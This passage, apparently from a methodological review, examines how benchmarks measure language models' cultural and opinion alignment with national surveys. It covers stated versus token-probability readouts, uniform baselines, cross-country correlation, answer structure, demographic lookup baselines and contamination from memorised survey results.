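Stated percentages were the most accurate readout in the 2024 benchmark, but Liu and colleagues object that these percentages may describe answers the model would never give. They call the stated percentages the model's "knowledge distribution" and the token probabilities its "behavior distribution", because the token probabilities determine which letter the model outputs.

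They tested three open models on the World Values Survey, with prompts that asked for an answer from, say, "a typical respondent from Mongolia". They call this persona steering, although the wording is close to a third-person prompt. Their alignment score is one minus the Wasserstein distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1, so higher is better. They also took the top option from each readout and scored it against the country's most common answer. An exact match scores 1, and the score falls with each step between the two answers on the scale.

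| Model | Alignment score: token / stated | Accuracy of top option: token / stated | Questions with the same top option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.765 / 0.875 | 0.799 / 0.809 | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.804 / 0.865 | 0.813 / 0.791 | 62.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.779 / 0.843 | 0.748 / 0.765 | 60.5% |

On average, the two readouts have different top options on 37% of the questions. The stated percentages have clearly higher alignment scores for all three models. Calling them "knowledge" is still generous, because their top options are hardly better at identifying a country's most common answer, and for Llama they are slightly worse.

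Their advantage is in how widely they spread people over the options. Liu and colleagues measure the spread with normalized entropy:

H = −Σ P(i) log P(i) / log n

Here *n* is the number of options. The result is 0 when one option has the entire share and 1 when all options have equal shares. A four-way split of 95, 3, 1 and 1% has an entropy of 0.18, and a split of 60, 20, 15 and 5% has an entropy of 0.77. When the prompt named no group, the entropy on the World Values Survey questions was between 0.17 and 0.51 for the token probabilities and between 0.83 and 0.87 for the stated percentages. The entropy of the countries' real answers averaged 0.77.

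Persona prompts gave much the same pattern in a larger test with six models and the three parts of the 2024 benchmark. The average entropy was 0.32 for token probabilities, 0.85 for stated percentages and 0.75 for people. The models' stated percentages are somewhat too even, which can inflate the score for a country whose opinions are evenly spread, as apparently happened with Mongolia.

The 37% is hard to interpret because it counts a near tie, such as 36 to 35%, the same as a complete reversal. The two prompts also set different tasks. In one, the model gives a single answer for a typical respondent, and in the other it gives a distribution based on its understanding of "how humans may respond". The median answer may not be the most common one, so a model could state a country's percentages perfectly and still choose a different option for the typical respondent without making a mistake.

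The low entropy of the token probabilities has a similar explanation. A typical respondent gives one answer, so a model that can predict that answer with confidence should put nearly all its probability on it. The resulting probabilities are a poor estimate of the population distribution, but the prompt called only for a typical respondent's answer.

### A mixture of the two

Liu and colleagues propose to combine the readouts. If T is the token-probability distribution and S the stated distribution, the mixture is

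D = wT + (1 − w)S

with a weight *w* between 0 and 1. In the question about family, T was 21, 65, 10 and 4%, and S was 40, 35, 15 and 10%. With *w* = 0.36, the mixture is about 33, 46, 13 and 8%. "Rather important" is now on top, as in the token probabilities, but the other options keep much of their stated shares.

They fit *w* by minimising the total variation distance between the mixture and the stated percentages, plus a penalty scaled by a multiplier. The penalty applies whenever the mixture's top option differs from the token readout's, and it is proportional to the lead of the mixture's top option. For GlobalOpinionQA, the fitted weights ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.58 for Llama and OLMo.

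Across the six models and three datasets, the stated percentages and the token probabilities had the same top option on 71.6% of the questions. Liu and colleagues call this figure behavioural consistency. The mixture raised it to 95.6%, but the average distance from the real human answers, on a scale from 0 to 100%, also rose, from 28.8% to 33.8%.

Much of the gain in consistency follows from the method, because consistency means agreement with the token probabilities, and a mixture that gives them enough weight must agree with them. With *w* = 1 it would reach 100% without improving any prediction. The five-point increase in distance makes the mixture worse than the stated percentages for estimating what a public thinks. Its average entropy of 0.73 is close to the human 0.75, so it has about the right amount of disagreement but distributes it less accurately among the answers. Liu and colleagues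 chose the multiplier that maximised consistency minus distance. Someone who cares more about accuracy than consistency would choose another value.

They also looked for supporting evidence in BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge such as food and celebrations, which covers 11 of the World Values Survey's countries and territories. They correlated each country's BLEnD accuracy with its alignment score, using six models and two kinds of question. The correlation was higher for the mixture than for the stated percentages in 10 of the 12 cases, though the token probabilities alone had the highest correlation in four. Because the prompts used for the alignment scores named no country, the correlations show that the models' general answers are closer to those of countries where their BLEnD accuracy is higher. They don't show whether the models can accurately predict those countries' answers.

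### Newer models, and models trained on human behaviour

The difference between describing and sampling persists in much newer models. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on economic games and a Big Five personality questionnaire. They prompted each model repeatedly for individual answers and pooled them. For 17 of the models, they also report the results of a single question about the whole population, which the model answered with percentages. Although these tests are not surveys of national values, the comparison is useful because the samples come from separate prompts, unlike the strings of 30 letters.

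The table gives the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution on three of the nine tasks, with the pooled answers first and the stated percentages second. Lower is better. The games use a scale from 0 to 100 and the questionnaire items have five options.

| Model | First move in a game | Questionnaire item, given a person's demographics | Questionnaire item, given the person's 49 other answers |
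|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 / 8.85 | 0.73 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 / 6.54 | 0.88 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 / 5.36 | 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.36 / 0.44 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 / 32.31 | 0.43 / 0.78 | 0.49 / 0.87 |

In the games, the percentages stated by the general-purpose models Claude, GPT and Gemini are three to four times as close to human behaviour as their pooled answers. The model gets the same instructions every time, so nothing in the prompt makes one simulated player differ from another. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 5 was 57 points from the human distribution, apparently because it always made the same move while 57% of people made the other one.

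The last column shows an exception that Huang and colleagues do not emphasise. When the prompt included a person's 49 other answers, pooling was slightly more accurate than stating percentages for 12 of the 13 general-purpose models with both results. The differences between real people supplied the variety that the models had not produced themselves. This suggests that simulating a country's population requires detailed and varied descriptions of respondents, because prompting a model with "someone from Egypt" a thousand times will mostly produce the same answers.

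Centaur-70B, trained on data from psychology experiments, shows the opposite pattern. It came second of the 20 models on pooled distributions but last of the 17 on stated ones, and its pooled answers were better than its stated ones on all nine tasks. The standard deviation of its pooled answers was 93% of the human figure, compared with 53 to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. Training on individual choices may have taught Centaur to give each answer about as often as people do, without teaching it to state those frequencies.

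Huang and colleagues say that behaviour-tuned models in general tend to do better on pooled answers, but their detailed results support this strongly only for Centaur. Of the other three such models with both results, two did better with pooled answers on five of the nine tasks and one on only three. Centaur still shows that stated percentages are not always the best evidence of what a model has learned about people. A model like this may state a poor distribution just because it is bad at writing percentages.

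### Simulated behaviour and the model's own answers

In the experiments with persona prompts, the stated percentages ("knowledge") and the token probabilities ("behavior") are both predictions about a country, because both prompts name the group. The model gives one prediction in percentages and the other as a single letter. "Behavior" here means how the model responds when asked to simulate a respondent, so the two labels don't separate what a model knows about Egyptians from what it thinks itself.

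Suppose a model writes that 70% of Egyptians agree that men make better business executives than women do, but chooses "disagree" when asked for the answer of a typical Egyptian. Liu and colleagues count mismatches of this kind. The model's default stance may have influenced the second answer, or the model may have made two different guesses about Egyptians. To find out which, a researcher would also have to ask the question without specifying a country, and check whether the model's single-letter answers for Egypt err mainly in the direction of its own answer.

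Even if the readouts matched, they would not reveal the model's default stance either. They also would not show whether the model takes Egyptian attitudes into account when it advises an Egyptian user. Finding that out requires tests in conversation.

Even with the group removed from the prompts, the two readouts do not both measure the default stance. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the top options from the two readouts still differed on about 38% of the questions. The percentage prompt still asked how humans may respond, so its result describes people in general. The single-letter prompt was closer to a plain question, but it still asked the model to "simulate an answer".

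Token probabilities after a plain question, or answers from many fresh conversations, are the suitable readouts for a model's default stance. Concentrated answers are informative here, because a model that gives the same answer 99 times out of 100 has a lopsided default on that wording. If asked to state how often it would choose each option, the model would only be predicting its own answers, and the prediction could be as far from them as GPT-4's simulated coin flips were from the odds in the prompt.

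## Why an agreement score mixes prediction with stance

An agreement score looks the same whether the model was forecasting a country's answers or giving its own. An invented example shows how much this can matter. In a country where 80% of people say "yes" to a yes-or-no question, model A predicts that 80% will say "yes", but when nobody mentions the country, it says "yes" only 10% of the time. Model B predicts 60% and by default says "yes" 75% of the time. With two options, total variation is simply the gap between the two "yes" shares. Subtracting it from one gives these scores:

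| Answers compared with the country's | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Country prediction | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Default stance | 0.30 | 0.95 |

A benchmark that reported the prediction scores as "alignment" would rank A first, while one that reported the default scores as "alignment" would rank B first, and both rankings would be calculated correctly. A pollster estimating opinion in this country should choose A, while someone who wants a chatbot whose own answers resemble local opinion should choose B, though only for this country. In a neighbouring country where 20% say "yes", A's default would score 0.90 and B's 0.45.

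Persona prompts make the ranking harder still to interpret, because they seem to mix the two. Suppose a share *w* of each model's persona answers follows its prediction and the rest follows its default. The scores are then

A: 0.30 + 0.70*w*  B: 0.95 − 0.15*w*

A scores higher than B only if *w* is above roughly 0.76. B's score falls as it plays the role more faithfully, because its prediction is worse than its default. Researchers rarely know *w*, and it may differ between the two models.

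A rise in the score over time is just as ambiguous. A scores 0.65 with *w* at 0.5. If its next version scores 0.79, that version may be playing the role more fully, with *w* at 0.7 and the same default. Or *w* may be unchanged while the default has moved from 10% "yes" to 38%. Users who never mention their country would notice only the second change.

### Flat populations reward vague answers

Even when the prompt is clear, the score depends on how evenly a population's answers are spread. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers matched the percentages that OLMo-3.1-32B stated when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, behind the United States, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Egypt and Myanmar were near the bottom.

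Mongolian respondents spread themselves almost evenly over the answer options, so an answer that commits to nothing fits them well. Liu and colleagues also calculated what a model would score by giving every option the same share:

| Stated percentages, no country in the prompt | Mongolia | Myanmar | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.879 | 0.783 | 0.905 |
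| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.875 | 0.772 | 0.906 |
| Same share for every option | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.800 |

OLMo's score for Mongolia is only 0.025 above that of a uniform answer, which contains no information about anyone. The margin is 0.017 for Myanmar and 0.092 for the United States. The raw scores put Mongolia and Myanmar at opposite ends of the ranking, but OLMo does little better than a uniform answer for either country.

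Mongolia's second place is its highest rank across the six models that Liu and colleagues tested. Its other ranks were 8th, 15th, 15th, 18th and 26th. The scores are so close together that small differences move a country many places. For OLMo, Brazil ranks 21st with a score of 0.863, which is 0.025 below Mongolia's.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that another model, DeepSeek-R1, matched Mongolia and Slovakia surprisingly well. The researchers suggested that the model might have picked up indirect signals about these societies from regional media or from texts in other languages. The flatness of Mongolian opinion is a simpler explanation, and they have since revised their account.

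The earlier paper compared DeepSeek-R1's score for each country with the score the average human distribution would get. The model matched Mongolia and Slovakia less closely than that average did.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the stated percentages with their mixture of stated percentages and token probabilities in the later paper, Mongolia fell by 11.3 places on average, and from 2nd to 10th for OLMo. They treat this as a correction of the ranking, but the drop is weak evidence for that. Token probabilities are concentrated on a few options, so mixing them in will usually move an answer away from a population whose responses are spread evenly, however well the model can predict that population's answers.

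Reporting a uniform baseline next to the score exposes the problem. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) included one when it tested whether models could predict World Values Survey answers from people's demographics. Two of the four models tested, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, did worse than the baseline.

### Countries resemble one another

A high score for Denmark is evidence of something specifically Danish only if the scores for other countries are lower. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) represents each country as a list giving the share of its population in favour on each topic. The correlations between the lists for the countries studied are all positive, and most are between 0.7 and 0.95. These are mainly countries where people speak English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, so culturally more distant pairs may well have lower correlations.

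The similarity limits how specific a close match can be. If a model's list correlates with country X at *r*, and X correlates with country Y at *ρ*, the model's correlation with Y must lie between

*rρ* − √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *ρ*²)) and *rρ* + √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *ρ*²))

If a model's answers correlate with Danish opinion at 0.9, and Danish opinion correlates with Dutch opinion at 0.9, then the model's answers correlate with Dutch opinion at no less than 0.62 and possibly as high as 1, even if its developers never considered Dutch opinion.

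The models that Rystrøm and colleagues tested had agreement scores of only about 0.4. At that level, a model's agreement with a neighbouring country could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.76, so it could match that country much better than the one it was scored against. They therefore also checked whether each model agreed more with American opinion than with opinion in the countries where people natively speak the prompt's language. Five of six models did in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

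Correlation also ignores the overall level of support. A model that puts support 20 points too high on every topic still has a correlation of 1.

A country close to the world average can also get a good score by default. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, told ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries and compared the results with published scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. The models' portraits of all 20 countries clustered near the middle of the scales. India had the smallest error, which Sukiennik and colleagues call "merely incidental" because India itself is close to the global average. They propose to divide by the error instead:

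deviation ratio = (country's distance from the global average) / (models' distance from the country)

On this measure the United States leads by a wide margin with 1.99. India has 1.02, Egypt 0.80 and Bangladesh, in last place, 0.59.

A model that ignored the country and always answered with the global average would have a ratio of 1 for every country, because its distance from each country would equal that country's own distance from the average. Fifteen of the 20 countries have ratios below 1. Going by the formula, the global average would have been closer to those countries' published scores than the models' role-play was on average. This result is much worse than the word "alignment" suggests, and it concerns how well the models describe countries.

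AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) designed their test in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* to account for the resemblance between countries. They paired Egyptian and American respondents of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status, which gave 303 personas for each country. They excluded a question for any pair whose members had answered it the same way. On a two-option question, a model that gives the same answer in both roles must then be wrong about one of them.

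GPT-3.5 gave the same answer as the real respondent in 26.0% of the remaining Egyptian cases and 39.3% of the American ones. Because the design excludes answers that Egyptians and Americans share, these percentages don't measure how well the model would do on the full set.

### Right on each question, wrong about how the answers fit together

Most agreement scores compare answers one question at a time and average the results. Suppose half of a population says religion should play a stronger role in society, and half says that mothers of young children should stay at home. If the same people hold both views, 50% of the population would say "yes" to both questions. Now suppose simulated respondents also split evenly on each question, but their two answers are unrelated. The agreement score would be perfect, even though only 25% of the simulated respondents would say "yes" to both.

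Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, introduced a measure that catches this error, the *self-correlation distance*. It takes three steps:

1. For every pair of questions, calculate the correlation between the answers across human respondents.
2. Calculate the same correlations across repeated runs of the model, treating each conversation as one respondent.
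3. Put each set of correlations in a matrix, subtract one matrix from the other, and take the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Libovický gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech. The models either gave a score straight away or wrote a justification first. The table shows some of the results for sampled answers to the English prompts, compared with the US survey. The mean squared difference measures error question by question, on answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lower is better in both columns.

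| Comparison | Mean squared difference | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, justification first | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| Mistral 7B, score only | 0.041 | 1.17 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, justification first | 0.059 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, score only | 0.074 | 2.13 |
| Pairs of countries | 0.009–0.069 | 0.64–0.95 |

Mistral with justifications is about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to one another, judged by the average answer to each question. But its self-correlation distance from Americans is far greater than that between any two countries in the comparison. Americans and Iranians, the most dissimilar pair of human populations, are 0.95 apart on this measure, and every model is further than that from Americans. The models' answers were also mostly too strongly correlated, so a simulated respondent's view on one issue predicted their other views more reliably than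 a real person's does.

Libovický describes a paradox in which the setups with the best average agreement often have the worst structure. Across all languages and countries, average error and structural error correlate at −0.39, but there are exceptions. In the American comparison, Mistral's score-only answers have the second-lowest average error and the lowest self-correlation distance. It is safer to conclude that average agreement gives little indication of whether a model gets the structure right.

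Part of the excess correlation may come from the procedure. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation per simulated respondent, and the prompt did not distinguish one respondent from another. If two conversations differ mainly in a random early answer, and the model keeps later answers consistent with it, the answers will correlate more strongly than those of real respondents, who also have different life histories. Giving each simulated respondent a detailed background of its own would show how much this contributes to the excess correlation.

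The decoding method could change the average error even more than the prompt did. With justifications and greedy decoding, Mistral's mean squared difference from the Americans was 0.188 instead of 0.022. The difference between Germany and Iran is smaller, at 0.069. Libovický recommends at least 100 samples and several metrics, but many of the earlier studies he reviews took a single answer or at most ten.

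### A lookup table as the competitor

Even with a clear label and a specific match, a score such as 0.86 doesn't show whether a model's predictions are any good. In *WorldValuesBench*, models had to predict a participant's answer from country, urban or rural residence, and level of education. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were within 0.2 of the human distribution on 75% of the 36 questions, but within 0.1 on only a third.

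Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested whether simulated respondents predict real people's survey answers better than a very simple lookup table. The table is built from one part of the survey and returns the most common answer among people with the same demographic profile. They compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B on respondents outside that part. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries.

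On the American questions, the models at best tied with the lookup table. On the World Values Survey, all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Using the larger models did not solve the problem.

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without such a baseline, because demographics never determine a person's opinion. But the comparison is arguably unfair to a model that reproduces a group's diversity. In a group where 62% answer "yes", the table would answer "yes" for everyone and be right about 62% of the members. A simulation that answers "yes" at random 62% of the time would reproduce the group's distribution exactly but match individuals only 0.62² + 0.38² = 53% of the time.

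Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection by also asking the models for probabilities and scoring these with log loss and the Brier score. A forecaster does best on both measures by stating its honest probabilities. The models still gave less probability to the real respondents' answers than the baseline did. Counting near misses as partly correct did not remove the gap either.

A more serious limitation is that the table is built from real answers to the same question in the same country, so nobody could build one for a country that has never been surveyed. The result shows that these models add nothing to individual prediction where good data exist, but not how they compare with the alternatives where there are none. The finding also applies only to prompts that list a person's demographics, as Chen and colleagues point out, and not to models trained on survey responses.

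The study's other main result explains how a model can fit a country reasonably well overall and still misrepresent the groups within it. Political leaning explains only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Suppose a country has two equally large groups, and 55% of one and 45% of the other say "yes". A model that predicts 90% and 10% gets the overall figure of 50% right. Its agreement score for the whole country would be perfect, even though it has turned a 10-point gap between the groups into an 80-point gap.

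Such errors could mislead anyone who uses simulated respondents to decide which group to target. In a test of that task, the models exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and picked the wrong group in 50 to 72% of cases. The model tested with GlobalOpinionQA made the same kind of error between countries when it predicted Russians' views on premarital sex.

### What seven benchmarks can support

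Published benchmarks differ in all these respects, often under the same name. Two other often-cited studies belong in the comparison with the five already introduced. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to answer as citizens of particular countries, in the local language, to find out whether errors were more common in languages with few websites. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) compared GPT models with survey data from 107 countries, using only English prompts, according to Sukiennik and colleagues. Libovický lists this study among those that use personas and greedy decoding.

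The last column of the table gives the claim that each design can support, in terms of country prediction and default stance.

| Study | Prompt | Readout | Reference data | Authors' word | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Persona with six traits, in English or Arabic | Majority of five sampled answers for each wording | Individual answers to 30 World Values Survey questions, Egypt and United States | Cultural alignment, as a proxy for knowledge | How well a model predicts people where matched Egyptians and Americans differ |
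| Zhao and colleagues | Predict a participant's answer from country, residence and education | One rating per participant, pooled | World Values Survey answers to 36 questions | Value prediction, awareness | Simulation accuracy for large pooled groups |
| Tao and colleagues | Persona, in English | One answer, greedy decoding | World Values Survey and European Values Study | Cultural bias, cultural alignment | Country prediction from persona answers; default stance only from answers without a persona |
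| Kazemi and colleagues | Answer as a citizen of the country, in its language | Mean of three numerical answers | National averages on 94 World Values Survey questions | Value representation, cultural fidelity | Rough accuracy in predicting a country's average |
| Rystrøm and colleagues | Imagine a survey of random people, in one of four languages | Another model labels the imagined answers for or against | Share in favour in the joint European and World Values Surveys | Cultural alignment | Prediction for an unnamed public, with language as the clue |
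| Sukiennik and colleagues | "Your role is an average person from" a country, in 20 languages | One option, averaged over three calls | Published Hofstede scores for 20 countries | Cultural value alignment | Persona-based country prediction on six dimensions |
| Liu and colleagues, the earlier paper | No country, persona, or persona plus five real distributions | Stated percentages | World Values Survey distributions for 66 countries and regions | Opinion alignment | Country prediction when the prompt names a country; otherwise a description of people in general |

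Of the benchmarks in the table, only the study by Tao and colleagues clearly measures a default stance. The others prompt a model to play someone, to predict someone's answers, or to state percentages that are most naturally read as a description of people. Whether a close match with a population should be called "alignment" is a separate question, but even readers who accept the term need to know what the researchers matched.

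Sukiennik and colleagues found that Chinese-made models were good at answering as an average American, but this doesn't support their conclusion that there is "no reason for concern" that these models will impose misaligned values on users. The researchers had instructed the models to answer as Americans. They didn't measure the models' default stance or deference to the user, which would shape what the models tell an American who simply asks for advice. Likewise, a model that does badly at answering as an average Chinese person may represent Chinese views inaccurately, which is different from favouring American values.

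Rystrøm and colleagues' imagined surveys are a harder case. They deliberately leave out the country because they want to measure the model's "default" alignment rather than its ability to emulate a culture. But they still ask the model what ten random people would say, so its answer is a prediction about people whose nationality it has to infer. It may infer from a Danish prompt that the people are Danes, much as JEV seemed to take Arabic as a clue about an unnamed respondent. The study therefore measures which population the model assumes by default, not the model's own stance.

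This distinction may also explain why studies disagree about whether prompting in a country's language helps. In their earlier paper, Liu and colleagues report that switching to the country's language brought the models' stated percentages closer to that country's in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score across models was 0.812 with an English prompt that named no country. It rose to 0.837 with a Chinese prompt, and to 0.836 with an English prompt that told the model to be Chinese. Durmus and colleagues, and later Wedgwood and colleagues, had found little benefit from translation. Both groups asked the models for an answer, while Liu and colleagues asked for a distribution, and the prompt's language can indicate which public a model should describe. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the studies also differ in their models and scores. It could be tested by making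 both requests to the same models in the same languages.

Kazemi and colleagues count a model's answer as an error if it differs from the national average by at least 50% of that average. This is a problem because the result depends on which end of the scale the survey designers called 1. If the average is 8 and the model's answer is 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, the difference is 3, or 37.5% of the average, so the answer passes. If the questionnaire ran in the opposite direction, the same opinions would be coded as 3 and 6, and the answer would be an error because the difference would be 100% of the average.

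Their comparison across languages is less prone to this flaw because all countries answered nearly the same items, and it concerns knowledge in any case. The share of the world's websites in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's error rates and 72% of the variation in GPT-4 Turbo's. The models tended to predict citizens' answers less accurately when the language had fewer websites. That is consistent with models learning about publics from text, though translation may also contribute. For example, native speakers who checked the questionnaires found that the Hausa version used a word for terrorism where the English one had "crime".

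Some of these researchers say plainly what they measure. Zhao and colleagues call their task "value prediction" and the ability it tests "awareness", and they warn that a deployed model should avoid stereotypes and not always base its answers on a user's demographics. AlKhamissi and colleagues define "alignment" as similarity to real respondents and treat it as a proxy for how much the model knows about a culture.

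AlKhamissi and colleagues found that all four of their models did better on Americans than on Egyptians, with average scores of 59.1 and 47.2 out of 100 when near misses earn partial credit. They call this "Anglocentric bias". By their own definition, the result means that the models predict Egyptians' answers less accurately. To show that the models also favor American answers, one would have to ask them the same 30 questions without a persona.

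## Whether accurate predictions come from remembered survey results

When a model correctly predicts how Egyptians answer a survey question, it may have inferred the answer from other information about Egypt or reproduced the published result from its training data. Benchmarks built on Wave 7 of the World Values Survey can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because the results were public before developers trained the models. Any result published before a model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, may be in that data.

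### Four routes to the right answer

Suppose a model correctly predicts that most Egyptians agree that men make better business executives than women. At least four kinds of training text could have helped.

- **The questionnaire.** The model may recognise the sentence as a World Values Survey item. Remembered wording contains no information about Egyptians, but it may lead the model to text that does.
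- **The result itself**, in a table, a journal article or a news story. A *remembered aggregate* is a published survey percentage that a model learned in training and can reproduce.
- **General descriptions of Egypt**, for instance as a country with traditional gender roles, without any figures.
- **Related facts** from which the model can infer the answer, such as the share of Egyptian women in paid work, or Jordanians' answers to the same question.

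Each route tends to produce different mistakes. A model that relies on remembered aggregates should be almost exactly right about widely reported figures and much worse on questions with no published results. A model that relies on general descriptions usually gets the direction right but is prone to exaggerate, as in the GlobalOpinionQA prediction about Russians and premarital sex. That model wasn't reciting the published table. Inference from related facts should go wrong mainly where a country differs from its neighbours, or where one of its attitudes doesn't fit the others.

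Real predictions probably mix all of these. In the experiments of Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4 predicted religiosity far better than trust in institutions, although both sets of figures come from the same published survey. The model therefore seems to have relied more on general descriptions than on wholesale recall, but it may also have remembered the religion figures better because articles quote them more often.

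### Why the answer alone cannot settle it

Economists face the same problem when they ask models to "forecast" past economic figures, such as growth in a quarter that ended before the knowledge cutoff. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue that a model's ability to forecast without having seen the outcome is *non-identified*, an econometric term for a quantity that the available kind of data can't determine, however much of it one collects.

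The argument compares two models, of which only one exists. Let *t* be the moment just before a result came out, *I*ₜ the information available at that moment, and *I*ₐₗₗ everything in the training data, including the result. The researcher wants to know

*Y*\* = the answer of a model trained only on *I*ₜ

but can observe only

*Y* = the answer of the model trained on *I*ₐₗₗ

If a survey found 62% agreement and a model predicts 62%, the match doesn't show whether the prediction depended on the published result. A model trained only on *I*ₜ might also have predicted 62%, or it might have predicted 80%, in which case training on the published result corrected the error. A wrong prediction is no more conclusive. A model that predicts 70% may not have learned the survey figure, or it may have learned it and be simulating a forecaster who hasn't seen it.

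Experiments in the same paper give evidence that this happens. GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, could give the exact level of the S&P 500 share index on certain dates and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also asked it whether GDP growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, and told it to ignore any information from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that artificial cutoff and 98.0% of the time for quarters after it. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, though this can cover only about eight quarters.

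Hiding names didn't stop the model from recognizing the source either. When the researchers removed the company, numbers, places and dates from a transcript of an earnings call by Ethan Allen, a furniture maker, GPT-4o still named the company, quarter and year. Similarly, a model would probably still recognize the country if a survey researcher deleted "Egypt" from a prompt but left in a persona's religion, language and schooling.

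Two other remedies fail on theoretical grounds. A researcher can train a model to forget the results, but can't tell from its answers whether it has forgotten them or learned to conceal them. A researcher can also test the model on outcomes from after the cutoff, but a handful of outcomes is too small a sample to distinguish skill from undetected recall. Tests of recall can show that a model remembers a figure but can't rule it out, because another prompt might still bring the figure out. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat any measured recall as a lower bound.

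A model's answers about published surveys can still provide evidence of whether it remembers the results. Even when several explanations are compatible with an answer, some can be much more likely than others. For example, a model is far more likely to match an odd figure like 83.1% exactly if it has seen that figure.

Attitudes also change more slowly than stock prices. Liu and colleagues point out that most World Values Survey questions stay functionally consistent across waves, and that national teams reuse the earlier translation when a question is repeated. A model trained just before the release of Wave 7 could therefore have predicted many of its results by repeating those of Wave 6. For such questions *Y*\* and *Y* may be close, whereas for GDP they were far apart. This doesn't favour inference over recall, because the model would still have been relying on remembered aggregates from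 an earlier wave.

### Models that recognise the questionnaire

*It Knew Too Much* provides the most direct evidence of recall on a World Values Survey item. It tested models on generalized trust, the question of whether most people can be trusted or one needs to be careful. The models' answers correlated strongly with known survey results across language communities. Their responses also referred explicitly to those results and to the research literature, even without direct prompting. Subtle changes to the task design could strengthen or effectively remove the correlations.

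Unprompted references to published findings show that the models associate this question with those findings, but they don't quite prove that the answers came from memory, because a model can cite evidence it doesn't have. The model in GlobalOpinionQA cited surveys of Turkish citizens and then got the Turkish majority wrong. In *It Knew Too Much*, though, the answers accompanying the references did track the results, so recall is the natural explanation.

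Generalized trust may also be a special case. Few survey questions have such a large literature, so a model may have learned the trust figures for dozens of countries but no figures on whether people avoid carrying cash for safety. The sensitivity to task design matters more for other studies. If a small change to the task can make the correlation disappear in the same model, a weak match with survey results is poor evidence that the model hasn't learned them.

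Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured how well 21 models know four psychological questionnaires, which cover personality, values, moral foundations and dark traits such as narcissism. The World Values Survey isn't among them, but the values questionnaire, the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, often serves a similar purpose in model evaluation. The researchers set each model five tasks:

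1. Write out an item, given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number.
2. Fill in the most informative word of an item after the researchers had blanked it out.
3. Name the trait or value that an item measures.
4. Give the official score for each answer option, including items scored in reverse.
5. Choose the answer that would produce a requested score.

The table shows averages over the four questionnaires. The first column measures similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, and the third measures accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The last two columns give average errors in scale points, so lower values mean better knowledge.

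| Model | Item written out | Missing word | Trait named | Option scores | Requested score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 79% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 64% | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.41 | 30% | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.16 | 33% | 0.88 | 2.29 | 0.60 |
| Average of 21 models | 0.31 | 39% | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Han and colleagues take the high scores as evidence of strong contamination, but that seems too strong for the average model. Its reconstructions are no closer to the items' real wording than a plain definition of the trait, which has a similarity of 0.32 with the items.

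The last three tasks also partly test reading comprehension. Anyone who reads "I see myself as someone who is reserved" can guess that it measures extraversion and that agreeing lowers the score. The paper compares these results with random guessing, but a better comparison would be with results on the same tasks using newly written items, which no model could have memorised.

The evidence that GPT-5 recalled questionnaire items is much harder to explain in other ways. A questionnaire's name and an item's number give no hint of the item's content, yet GPT-5's reconstructions were well above the level of a definition. Recall also increased with model size within the GPT-5 family. GPT-5 nano recovered 34% of the missing words, GPT-5 mini 54% and the full GPT-5 79%. Finding no leakage in small models therefore doesn't show that the largest ones have none.

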